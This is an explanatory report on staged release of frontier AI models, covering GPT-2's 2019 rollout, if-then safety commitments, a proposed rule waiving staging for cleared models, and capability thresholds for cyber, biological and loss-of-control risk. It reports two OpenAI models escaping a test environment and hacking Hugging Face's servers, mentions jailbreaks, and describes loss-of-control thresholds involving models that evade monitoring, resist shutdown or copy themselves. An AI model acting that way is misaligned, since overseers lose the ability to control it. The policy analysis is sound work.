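# Staged release of frontier AI models: capability thresholds and the costs of delay

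## What is staged release, and where did it come from?

Staged release, or staggered release, means making a new artificial intelligence model available in steps, first to a few people or organisations and later to everyone. Between steps, the developer looks for dangers, fixes what it can and decides whether to continue. Companies mostly use staged release for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the strongest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The last step is general release, when any consumer or business customer can use the model.

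*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a paper on ways of publishing AI systems, defines staged release as releasing a system gradually over a predetermined period and using the intervals between stages to watch for malicious users and study possible harms. According to the paper, these intervals have no standard length, and serious research on social effects takes weeks or months, sometimes years.

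Developers can limit a release in several ways. They can publish a weaker version of the model and keep the strong one, as OpenAI did in 2019. They can offer the full model to a short list of users. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts in September 2026, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Or they can open the model to many people with some functions switched off. For example, they might let customers chat with the model but block fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data) or use in software that lets the model work through long tasks alone. Developers can also combine these approaches, say by giving all functions to a few partners and a reduced set to everyone else.

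Some other practices can look like staged release from outside. One is permanent restriction, where a company never means to open a model to the public. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying a report by the news site Axios, mentions the idea of letting companies and scientists use the advanced systems for their work while never giving the public access at full strength. Another is a delay for everyone. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, moved the early training of its next model from November 2026 to January. No outsider could learn anything about that model in the meantime, because it did not exist yet. Companies also sometimes let customers in gradually because they have too few servers. Their waiting lists may look just like that of a company worried about hackers,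 but they only need more computing capacity to admit the next group. Under staged release, somebody must first learn something about the model's risks or fix something.

### GPT-2, the nine-month experiment

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and found that it could write coherent paragraphs. About half its samples on familiar subjects were reasonable. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam and phishing.

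So OpenAI published a much smaller version and kept back the full model, the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model anyway. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large AI models, explains that OpenAI held the model back to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt.

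In May 2019 OpenAI described two mechanisms. One was staged release, which it defined as gradually releasing a family of models over time so that people could assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects after each stage. The other was sharing the larger models privately with partners in AI and security research. The table below gives model sizes in parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower counts for the smaller versions, including 117 million for the smallest, and the table uses its later counts.

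| Step in 2019 | Largest version open to the public | Versions that only partners could study |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | none announced |
| May | 355 million | 774 million and 1.5 billion |
| August | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | none |

OpenAI had no formula for moving from one release stage to the next. For the May decision, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would replicate the model, what evidence it had of actual use, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It acknowledged it was still uncertain about some of these factors.

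OpenAI's partners supplied much of what it learned. In August OpenAI reported research from Cornell in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had selected some of the samples. A later Cornell survey gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI counted the small gain from the 774-million version to the full model in favour of publishing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist positions and got synthetic propaganda for each. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

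By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but some could have gone unnoticed because anyone who had downloaded a version could run it unobserved. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It is also unclear how much the delay limited access to comparable models. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI still completed its schedule to give the field an example of a full staged release. The partner research is a clearer result of the staged release, and it depended on private access to models that the public could not yet download.

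### Why hosted access changed the practice

OpenAI could not undo any step of the GPT-2 release, even if that step proved to be a mistake. It published the model's weights (its parameters) as files, and a developer cannot recall files that other people have copied. A model published this way is called an open-weight model.

The developers of most of the strongest models of 2026 keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a chat application or an API, a connection over which a customer's software sends requests to the model. Because every request passes through machines that the developer controls, the developer can admit more users, remove some, switch off a function or shut down the whole model. Unlike GPT-2 once its full weights were out, these models can be withdrawn after release. In June 2026, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models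 that were already public, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, according to The Standard.

Safeguards also depend on control of the weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights may be able to undo that training, according to a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A developer that plans to publish the weights therefore has to restrict access first, for instance by hosting the model for a while. That restricted stage lasts only as long as the developer can keep the weights from leaking. Stability AI tried this approach in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

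The ability to withdraw a hosted model only partly replaces staged release, because withdrawal only prevents later use. If someone has used the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software or to write a working attack program, they keep the result after the company closes their account. The company also has to notice the misuse before it can act. Users have repeatedly found "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules, and a developer cannot respond to one it has not seen. Hosting makes mistakes easier to correct, which is a reason to worry less about modest risks, but it gives much less protection against harm that a single user can cause in an afternoon.

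### If-then commitments and the idea of a threshold

OpenAI made its 2019 decisions by judgement, case by case, and nobody had written down in advance what finding would have stopped the release. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a company publishing a policy that sets out such findings in advance. The first of these policies appeared that September.

The Carnegie Endowment's primer calls the underlying promise an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. The primer's author helped to develop the idea, so this is an advocate's account, though it also discusses limitations. In its worked example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical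 or biological weapon. A developer may deploy a model with this ability only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may keep the model at all only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.

The most direct way to test whether a model has reached the tripwire would be to ask novices to build a weapon with its help, but nobody can run that experiment. Evaluators instead set easier tasks, such as biology questions, and reason that a model that fails them would also fail to help someone build a weapon. Passing is less conclusive, because the real task is harder. A company can leave a safety margin by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, before the model clearly has it.

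Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected dangerous models soon could sign the same commitment as people who thought they would never arrive. The sceptics thought it would require little more than some testing. Sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published one, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A capability threshold is the level of ability in a dangerous field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, at which extra precautions become necessary.

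OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties deployment to capability thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and it requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these requirements. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

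Promises of this kind are about safeguards and need not involve stages. But a developer whose safeguards aren't good enough for a public release may still be able to manage the risk among fifty organisations that it knows by name. Restricting access to that small group then serves as a precaution while the developer works on others. It matters just as much for a conditional staging rule that a model without the dangerous capability doesn't trigger the commitment, so its developer has no reason under the commitment to make anyone wait.

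### The release channels

A hosted model usually reaches people through several channels, which its developer can open separately. These range from access for the developer's own staff to access for consumers, with government testers, trusted partners, enterprise customers and software developers in between.

Staged release begins with internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes between research in sealed test environments, internal deployment (employees using the model for practical work), and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Internal use carries risks that restricting outside customers does not address. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

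Government testers may come next. Google voluntarily gave the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon. Officials can also control who gets access. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 in June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

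A trusted partner is an organisation chosen to use the model before general release, often because it can test the model or put it to defensive use. The developer normally does the choosing, so a partner who publishes unflattering findings may fear losing early access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* raised this problem in 2021 and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" pick the early users instead.

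A developer can give businesses and consumers access at different times. Business customers sign contracts, can be identified, and stand to lose something if they break the terms. A developer can check a few hundred of them by hand, but not millions of consumers, which favours letting businesses in first. But the business product is often more powerful. API customers can automate thousands of requests, may be able to fine-tune the model, and can build it into products that strangers use, whereas consumers use chat software that the developer fully controls. A cautious developer could therefore reasonably open a limited chat product before the full API. Business Today relays a very different idea, in which enterprises and scientists would get access and the public would never get the full capabilities.

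### The turn of spring 2026

For the first few years, the thresholds mostly described capabilities that models did not yet have. The Carnegie Endowment's primer still assumed in 2024 that even the best models were not capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and a company could promise to withhold dangerous models before it had any.

In the spring of 2026 leading developers began to delay the public release of their strongest models. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter sceptical of the company's motives. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June, at the Trump administration's request, and Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon in September. The worry was now that hackers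 would use the models to attack banks, hospitals and government systems, rather than fake news and spam as in 2019.

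## How would a rule that waives staging for cleared models work?

A conditional staging rule would make staged release depend on test results. Before general release, testers would assess a new frontier model separately in several risk categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model clears a category if it lacks the dangerous capability or if its safeguards keep users from using that capability. A developer whose model clears every category could release it to everyone at once. If the model fails to clear any category, the developer would have to start with a small group of users.

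No company, government or researcher appears to have proposed exactly this rule. *Staged release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, came closest. It said that staging "seems superfluous" for a developer that assesses risks with a margin for error and is good at preventing misuse, but doubted that any developer yet did all of this well. That argument is about the competence of developers, whereas this rule would judge each model.

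The procedure below takes its capability thresholds from company safety policies and its other parts from other proposals. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a US law under which the government would evaluate the most capable models before public release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) criticised that proposal clause by clause, and *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) set out what a fair review would need, including time limits and appeals. The procedure combines these sources in a way their authors might not endorse.

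### From screening to a finding

Fully testing every small model would overwhelm the testers, so the rule needs a filter, usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. US rules and bills have set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and the EU's AI Act at 10²⁵, according to De Mooy. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute its model will use. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that better algorithms may produce high-risk systems with less compute. A compute threshold could therefore miss small dangerous models and send large harmless ones to the testers. De Mooy adds that further training after the main run can change what a model can do while using too little compute to push it over the threshold.

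Quick capability tests can catch some of the models that a compute threshold misses. Under the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a developer's policy on METR's website, the developer keeps checking its most advanced models against a general capability score and several "pre-hazard" scores. It deliberately set these scores low because simple benchmarks only roughly indicate dangerous abilities. A model needs only light precautions until it exceeds these scores, after which stricter ones apply.

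De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before training finishes, whether their model will face review. They could not do so under the US government's review framework in October 2026. The administration still had not released the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the unknowns.

The developer usually tests first, since it has the model, the computers and the people who know how to get the most out of the model. But it benefits if the model passes, so someone else should confirm any result that earns a waiver. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers were giving it versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government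 now has pre-release access to AI models*. Testers need those versions because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have carried out the request.

The government could instead certify private assessors, but Khan doubts that this is necessary. Private assessors help when there are too many products for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers, and an assessor has a conflict of interest if the developer pays it. Government testers can also work more closely with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Their main weakness is capacity. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that CAISI had less staff and computing power than the big technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body to test models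 across the industry, and other AI leaders have endorsed the idea (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). The conditional rule could work with any of these testers, as long as one named body issues the finding.

In each category, the testers assess the model's abilities first and then, if necessary, its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum finds this if-then sequence in company policies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company writes up the two assessments separately, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report.

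A model clears a category if its measured ability *c* is below the capability threshold *T* (*c* < *T*), or if the strength of its safeguards *s* is at least the required strength *R* (*s* ≥ *R*). The developer may skip staging only if the model clears every category, so a good result in biology cannot make up for a bad one in cyber. Each extra category also adds another chance of a false alarm. If testers wrongly failed harmless models 5% of the time in each of five categories, and the errors were independent, about 23% of harmless models would go through staging.

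Some tests will be inconclusive. If an inconclusive result counted as clearance, a developer could benefit from tests too weak to give a clear answer. It is safer to leave the category undecided until the testers have done more work or reached their deadline.

### From a finding to general release

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release, while Anthropic proposed in the same month that the government be able to block or reverse deployments that fail, according to Khan. If no one has the power to block a release, the conditional rule depends on the developer's promise to wait, which its customers and competitors have to trust.

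De Mooy suggests that a review should end in one of a fixed list of outcomes. The developer may proceed, proceed with conditions, or deploy to a limited group. Reviewers may instead order a delay of fixed length while they gather evidence, or restrict the model under a legal authority they identify. Each outcome would come with written reasons tied to published standards. By contrast, customers waiting for the US government to approve their access to GPT-5.6 had no published standard for working out when they would be approved.

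Under the conditional rule, a model that fails a category would go to government testers, then to trusted partners, and finally to everyone. The first two stages each need an exit condition, and a date alone is a poor one because a model that can break into a bank's systems on its first day can still do so on its seventy-fifth. The government stage could end when officials have measured the ability and warned those who must defend against it. The partner stage could end when the safeguards reach the required strength, or when defenders have fixed enough of the flaws the model can exploit.

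Exit conditions based on better defences have to be realistic. In the first month of restricted testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious software flaws across roughly 50 partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). If the developer had to wait for every flaw to be fixed, the restricted stage might never end. A workable condition might require fixes only for the worst flaws in widely used software. Defenders against biological weapons have no equivalent of a quick software patch, so a model that fails in that category would probably need better safeguards before it could leave the restricted stage.

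Clearance also has to expire when the model changes. Three events should trigger a new test:

- The developer updates the model, including by further training that uses little compute.
- The developer connects the model to new tools, such as software that lets it run programs or work for hours alone.
- A user or researcher finds an ability that the original tests missed.

Testing every small update would be wasteful, and in its proposal OpenAI calls for clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation. The developer should compare each update with the last version that testers examined. If it compares each update only with the previous one, ten small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without triggering a test.

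New tools are the hardest trigger to enforce because customers add them too. De Mooy points out that important capabilities increasingly come from several models working together, with shared memory and access to outside data, while current reviews examine one model at a time. A developer may not know that a customer has built such a system, so pre-release tests should include the strongest tools customers could plausibly add.

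If a public model fails a new test, its developer can return it to a restricted stage only if the model is hosted. Testers would therefore have to test an open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, before anyone published the weights.

The conditional rule would not cover internal use. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must address risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

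### The whole model or only its dangerous functions

If a model fails one category, the developer could restrict the whole model or only its dangerous functions. Restricting the whole model is simple, and outsiders can easily check compliance. But it also delays access for people who want the model for other purposes. For example, a hospital that wants help writing letters would have to wait because the model is good at writing attack programs.

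With function-level staging, the public gets a version without the dangerous functions, and vetted partners get the rest. OpenAI already does something similar with specialised models. In April 2026, according to R&D World, it limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners and restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, over biosecurity concerns. *Staged release* suggests withholding fine-tuning and long-task software at first. This doesn't require the developer to sort requests into safe and dangerous ones, but it inconveniences customers who want those functions for ordinary work.

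Function-level staging only works if the developer can separate the dangerous function from the useful ones. This is difficult in cybersecurity because a programmer who asks the model to find a flaw in code may want to repair it or exploit it. A filter strict enough to stop attackers also turns away many legitimate programmers. The conditional rule could therefore require staging the whole model by default and allow function-level staging if the developer shows that the restriction holds under attack.

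### Low ability or good safeguards

The rule would clear both a model that lacks a dangerous ability and a model that has the ability but also has good safeguards. The first clearance is more durable, because no prompt can get a working attack out of a model that cannot design one. The tester can still be wrong about the ability, and further training can add it, but the finding does not depend on how well the developer runs its service.

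Clearance based on safeguards depends on the whole service, and those safeguards can fail after the model is cleared. Someone may discover a new way around the refusals, the developer may loosen a filter after complaints, or a thief may copy the weights and run the model without any filter. It makes sense to grant this kind of clearance only on condition that the developer keeps the model on its own servers, watches for misuse, reports serious failures and repeats the safeguard tests at fixed intervals.

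A stricter rule could waive staging only for models with low ability. It would be easier to check, but the strongest models would nearly always go through the stages, whatever safeguards their developers built. A rule that also accepts good safeguards gives the developer of a dangerous model a reason to build them early.

### Deadlines, maximum lengths and appeals

Sometimes the testers will not reach a finding before the deadline. OpenAI's proposal would then let the developer release the model without penalty, even if CAISI missed the deadline only because it lacked staff or hardware. This protects developers from delays at CAISI and gives CAISI a reason to hurry. Khan objects that the check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and that a regulator's failure to finish its work would amount to permission to release the model.

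The opposite default, continued restriction, is safer if the model is dangerous, but it would let officials block any model by doing nothing, and a government with a grudge against one company would not need to give a reason. Khan suggests a time-limited extension. One extension of perhaps 15 days, followed by release if the testers still have no finding, seems a reasonable compromise, provided the testers have enough money to make missed deadlines rare. The testers' time should start only when they have working access to the model, because otherwise the developer could use it up by answering their questions slowly.

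A maximum length for the restricted stage raises a different problem, because testers have already found a danger by the time that stage begins. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the model is released unless the government invokes a defined legal authority to continue and states its basis. A hard maximum would give customers a date, but it could force the release of a model that had failed a category before anyone had reduced its dangers. Without a maximum, a temporary restriction could become permanent by default. The rule could instead let each restriction lapse after a fixed period unless the authority issued a new finding, with reasons, that the exit condition was still unmet.

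A developer that disagrees with a finding needs a way to challenge it. De Mooy proposes a written explanation, a specified way out of restriction, and an appeal to another government authority. A separate authority matters because the body that made the finding may not want to admit a mistake. In the US framework, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The appeal body would need people who are allowed to see classified test results, and it would have to decide within a week or two, because a ruling after the stage has ended would not help the developer.

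Such appeals help only when a harmless model is wrongly judged dangerous, because a developer has no reason to contest a mistaken clearance. A tester who disagreed with a clearance could have the right to ask the same appeal body to review it before release.

### An invented example

Suppose three developers finish comparable models on the same day, and each model goes through 10 days of tests. The models and all the periods are invented.

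Model A is below the threshold in every category. Its developer opens it to everyone on day 10.

Model B crosses the cyber threshold, and its safeguards are too weak for a public release. Government testers get it for 30 days, until day 40, and trusted partners then use it for 45 days. The developer meets the exit condition by the end of that period, and the model becomes public on day 85.

Model C has the same cyber ability as Model B, but its developer has built a public version with that ability blocked. Testers spend 20 more days trying to get around the block. They fail, and the public version comes out on day 30. The full version can still go through the same stages as Model B, so security teams may use the cyber functions long before anyone else.

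The table compares the conditional rule with two simpler policies. It assumes that developers run the 10 days of tests under all three and that a staged model always spends 75 days in restricted stages.

| Invented model | Conditional rule | Stage every frontier model | Stage none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: below every threshold | Day 10 | Day 85 | Day 10 |
| B: dangerous cyber ability, weak safeguards | Day 85 | Day 85 | Day 10 |
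| C: same ability, blocked in the public version | Day 30 | Day 85 | Day 10 |

Across the three models, the public waits 125 days in total under the conditional rule and 255 days if every model goes through the stages. The restrictions on Model B are the same in both cases, so the 130 days saved come from Models A and C. However, the conditional rule gives less protection if the testers have made a mistake. If they missed a dangerous ability in Model A, universal staging would have limited the model to known users for another 75 days.

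Whether that protection is worth the wait depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a cleared model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing such a model at once, *r* the share of that harm that staging would prevent, and *D* the loss from the delay. Skipping the stages is better when *p* × *r* × *H* is smaller than *D*. For very large harms, even a small chance of a wrong clearance can justify waiting. But *r* matters just as much, since a restricted stage prevents little harm if nobody looks for the ability missed during clearance.

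Staging every model avoids arguments about thresholds, and developers gain nothing by hiding an ability. But it doesn't reward the developers of Models A and C for making their models safer to release. Releasing every model without stages is the fastest policy, but it relies on withdrawing a model after something has gone wrong. A developer can also skip the stages and hold a dangerous model back from everyone until it is ready, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said in November 2026 that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. This pause went further than staging all of them would have.

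The conditional rule saves time only if a fair number of models are cleared. R&D World reported in June 2026 that cheap open-weight models and small specialised ones were, for now, below the cyber line the US government was drawing. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites people interviewed by Politico who said the government's vetting would also leave out lower-cost products. If nearly all the strongest models exceed the cyber threshold, their developers can earn a waiver only with safeguards as good as Model C's. Without such safeguards, the rule would have almost the same effect on flagship models as staging every one.

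### The incentive to pass

In the example, a clear result in cyber saves the developer of Model B 75 days. Some of the things a developer might do to get that result are welcome, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, leaving out a risky function that few customers want, or finishing its safeguards before the tests begin.

A developer might also make its model look safer than it is. Its staff could test with poor instructions and few tools, or stop as soon as they had a passing score. They could hold back a dangerous improvement until after clearance and then add it in an update. They could also plan a training run to stay just below a compute threshold. None of this requires an outright lie, since there is always another test the company could have run.

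Independent standards are one remedy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should inform the rules that bind them with their expertise, but not write them. Khan worries about a less obvious form of influence, in which developers shape the effect of even a neutral law by helping to write the benchmarks and supplying the measurements. Rereading the company's results would not solve this problem, so a government tester needs to run the model, choose some of the tasks, and keep those tasks secret until the test.

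Outside evaluators who work inside the company might notice weak testing that a visitor would miss. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such evaluators among its principles for legislation. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the groups may receive intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment requires. One of the groups, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

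The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that this access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. The initial assessments also focus on training and internal use, so they do not yet provide the independent finding a waiver would require. Similar access during release testing would make it much harder for a developer to hide a half-hearted effort.

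Penalties can also help, but only if somebody is likely to discover the weak testing. Suppose a developer saves 75 days by cheating, and the penalty is a longer restricted stage for its next model. If the chance of discovery is one in four, the penalty must add more than 300 days for the developer to lose time on average. If the chance is one in two, it must add more than 150 days. Frequent checks after release are therefore more promising than very long penalties, which a regulator might hesitate to impose on a product that millions of people want.

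The reward for cheating also depends on how sharply the rule divides models. If a model just above the threshold waits 75 days and one just below it doesn't wait at all, a tiny difference in score determines the entire delay. A graduated rule could require two weeks with trusted partners for a borderline model and all the stages for one far above the threshold. Developers and testers would then have less reason to dispute scores near the threshold, and a small measurement error in either direction would do less damage.

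## Which capabilities count as risk categories?

A conditional staging rule holds a model back only if the model fails a category, so the choice of categories largely decides which models have to wait. OpenAI has published a test for making that choice. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI closely tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to a severe harm.
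- Evaluators can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe, with thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- People could not already cause the harm at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

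Other rules set a much lower bar for severity. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, covers certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements, uses similar figures. An incident that did $5 billion of damage would therefore count as severe under this framework but fall far below the bar in OpenAI's other document.

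The comparison with older tools depends on the baseline. OpenAI uses 2021, before ChatGPT, while Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and existing tools. If those tools include last year's AI models, each new model may add only a little, and the public could end up with a dangerous ability without any single model crossing the threshold. A fixed date avoids this problem but leaves out what competitors have already released, which OpenAI addresses separately. It may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk.

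Ideally, a rule would limit risk directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* gives the example of aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have a long record of flights and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI, so most developers use capability thresholds instead.

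A grave danger can also be left off the list because it is hard to measure. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its "research categories", which it studies without applying thresholds. It explained that much of the expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that a weapon-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. A public rule that relied on government testers could still include nuclear weapons.

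### How developers divide a category into levels

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its capabilities significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm. It reaches Critical if they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. At Critical, the guidelines for all three tracked categories call for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

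Anthropic separates chemical and biological weapons capabilities into CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns new ones. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the company sets each level by identifying the main ways a model could lead to such harm and then the minimum abilities it would need. In an April 2026 update to its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added tracked capability levels in some domains.

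High and CB-1 are the natural triggers for a staging rule, because OpenAI's conditions on deployment begin at High. A public rule would need its own fixed wording, because a rule that referred to these levels would change whenever a company edited its policy. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

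### Cyberattack

The main fear is that AI will let criminals and hostile states carry out many more cyberattacks. A shortage of skilled hackers limits the number of attacks, and a model that does their work removes that limit. OpenAI worries that this could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model reaches Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies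 against well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra had become the first to meet the Critical threshold.

Google DeepMind's "cyber uplift level 1" covers models that help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Testers would have to estimate that harm to apply this threshold. Magic, a smaller developer, gives more concrete examples, such as a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten.

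Anthropic's 2025 policy had no threshold for cyber operations. The company listed them as a capability that needed more investigation, partly because defenders might use it too, and said it would consider phased deployment for models with advanced cyber skills. A restricted stage suits this category better than any other, because vetted defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it.

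### Biological and chemical weapons

The fear here is that a model will give a small group knowledge that previously took years of training to acquire. OpenAI expects a model at its High level to make attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. At its Critical level, the company worries about new agents that could kill millions.

A model reaches High if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class listed by the US Centers for Disease Control. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering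 or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold resembles OpenAI's High threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a web page that reproduces Anthropic's definitions, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", a condition that OpenAI's definition of High does not state. According to the same page, Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1.

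Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold, effective 26 May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports that the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic said the revision would better track the threat it was concerned about, and ConductAtlas reports that the company regarded it as a clarification. But a model that greatly helped a competent team without replacing its best specialist might have met the old wording and not the new one. If such a threshold decided who had to stage a release, a developer should not be able to revise it alone.

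Google DeepMind has a single capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if, in a set of reference scenarios, its help to people with low to medium resources would result in additional expected harm at a severe scale.

A restricted stage can keep dangerous biological capabilities away from unknown users while known laboratories use the model for medicine. But defenders can't quickly patch against a pathogen, so the stage is mainly useful for finishing and testing safeguards.

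### Loss of control

In this category, the danger comes from the model itself. A model might evade its developer's controls, resist being shut down, copy itself to other computers, or commit crimes without being told to.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists several abilities related to loss of control among its research categories, including autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, but it has no High or Critical level for loss of control itself. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. A model in the second tier has roughly the impact of an expert human on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection under a variety of tests. It can also evade monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model in the third tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects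 and works alone for long periods, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

Google DeepMind's two levels, which it calls illustrative, also combine a model's understanding of its situation with its ability to act unnoticed. At the first level, the company cannot rule out that, without extra mitigations, the model would significantly undermine human control. At the second, it cannot rule this out even when it monitors the model's relevant outputs.

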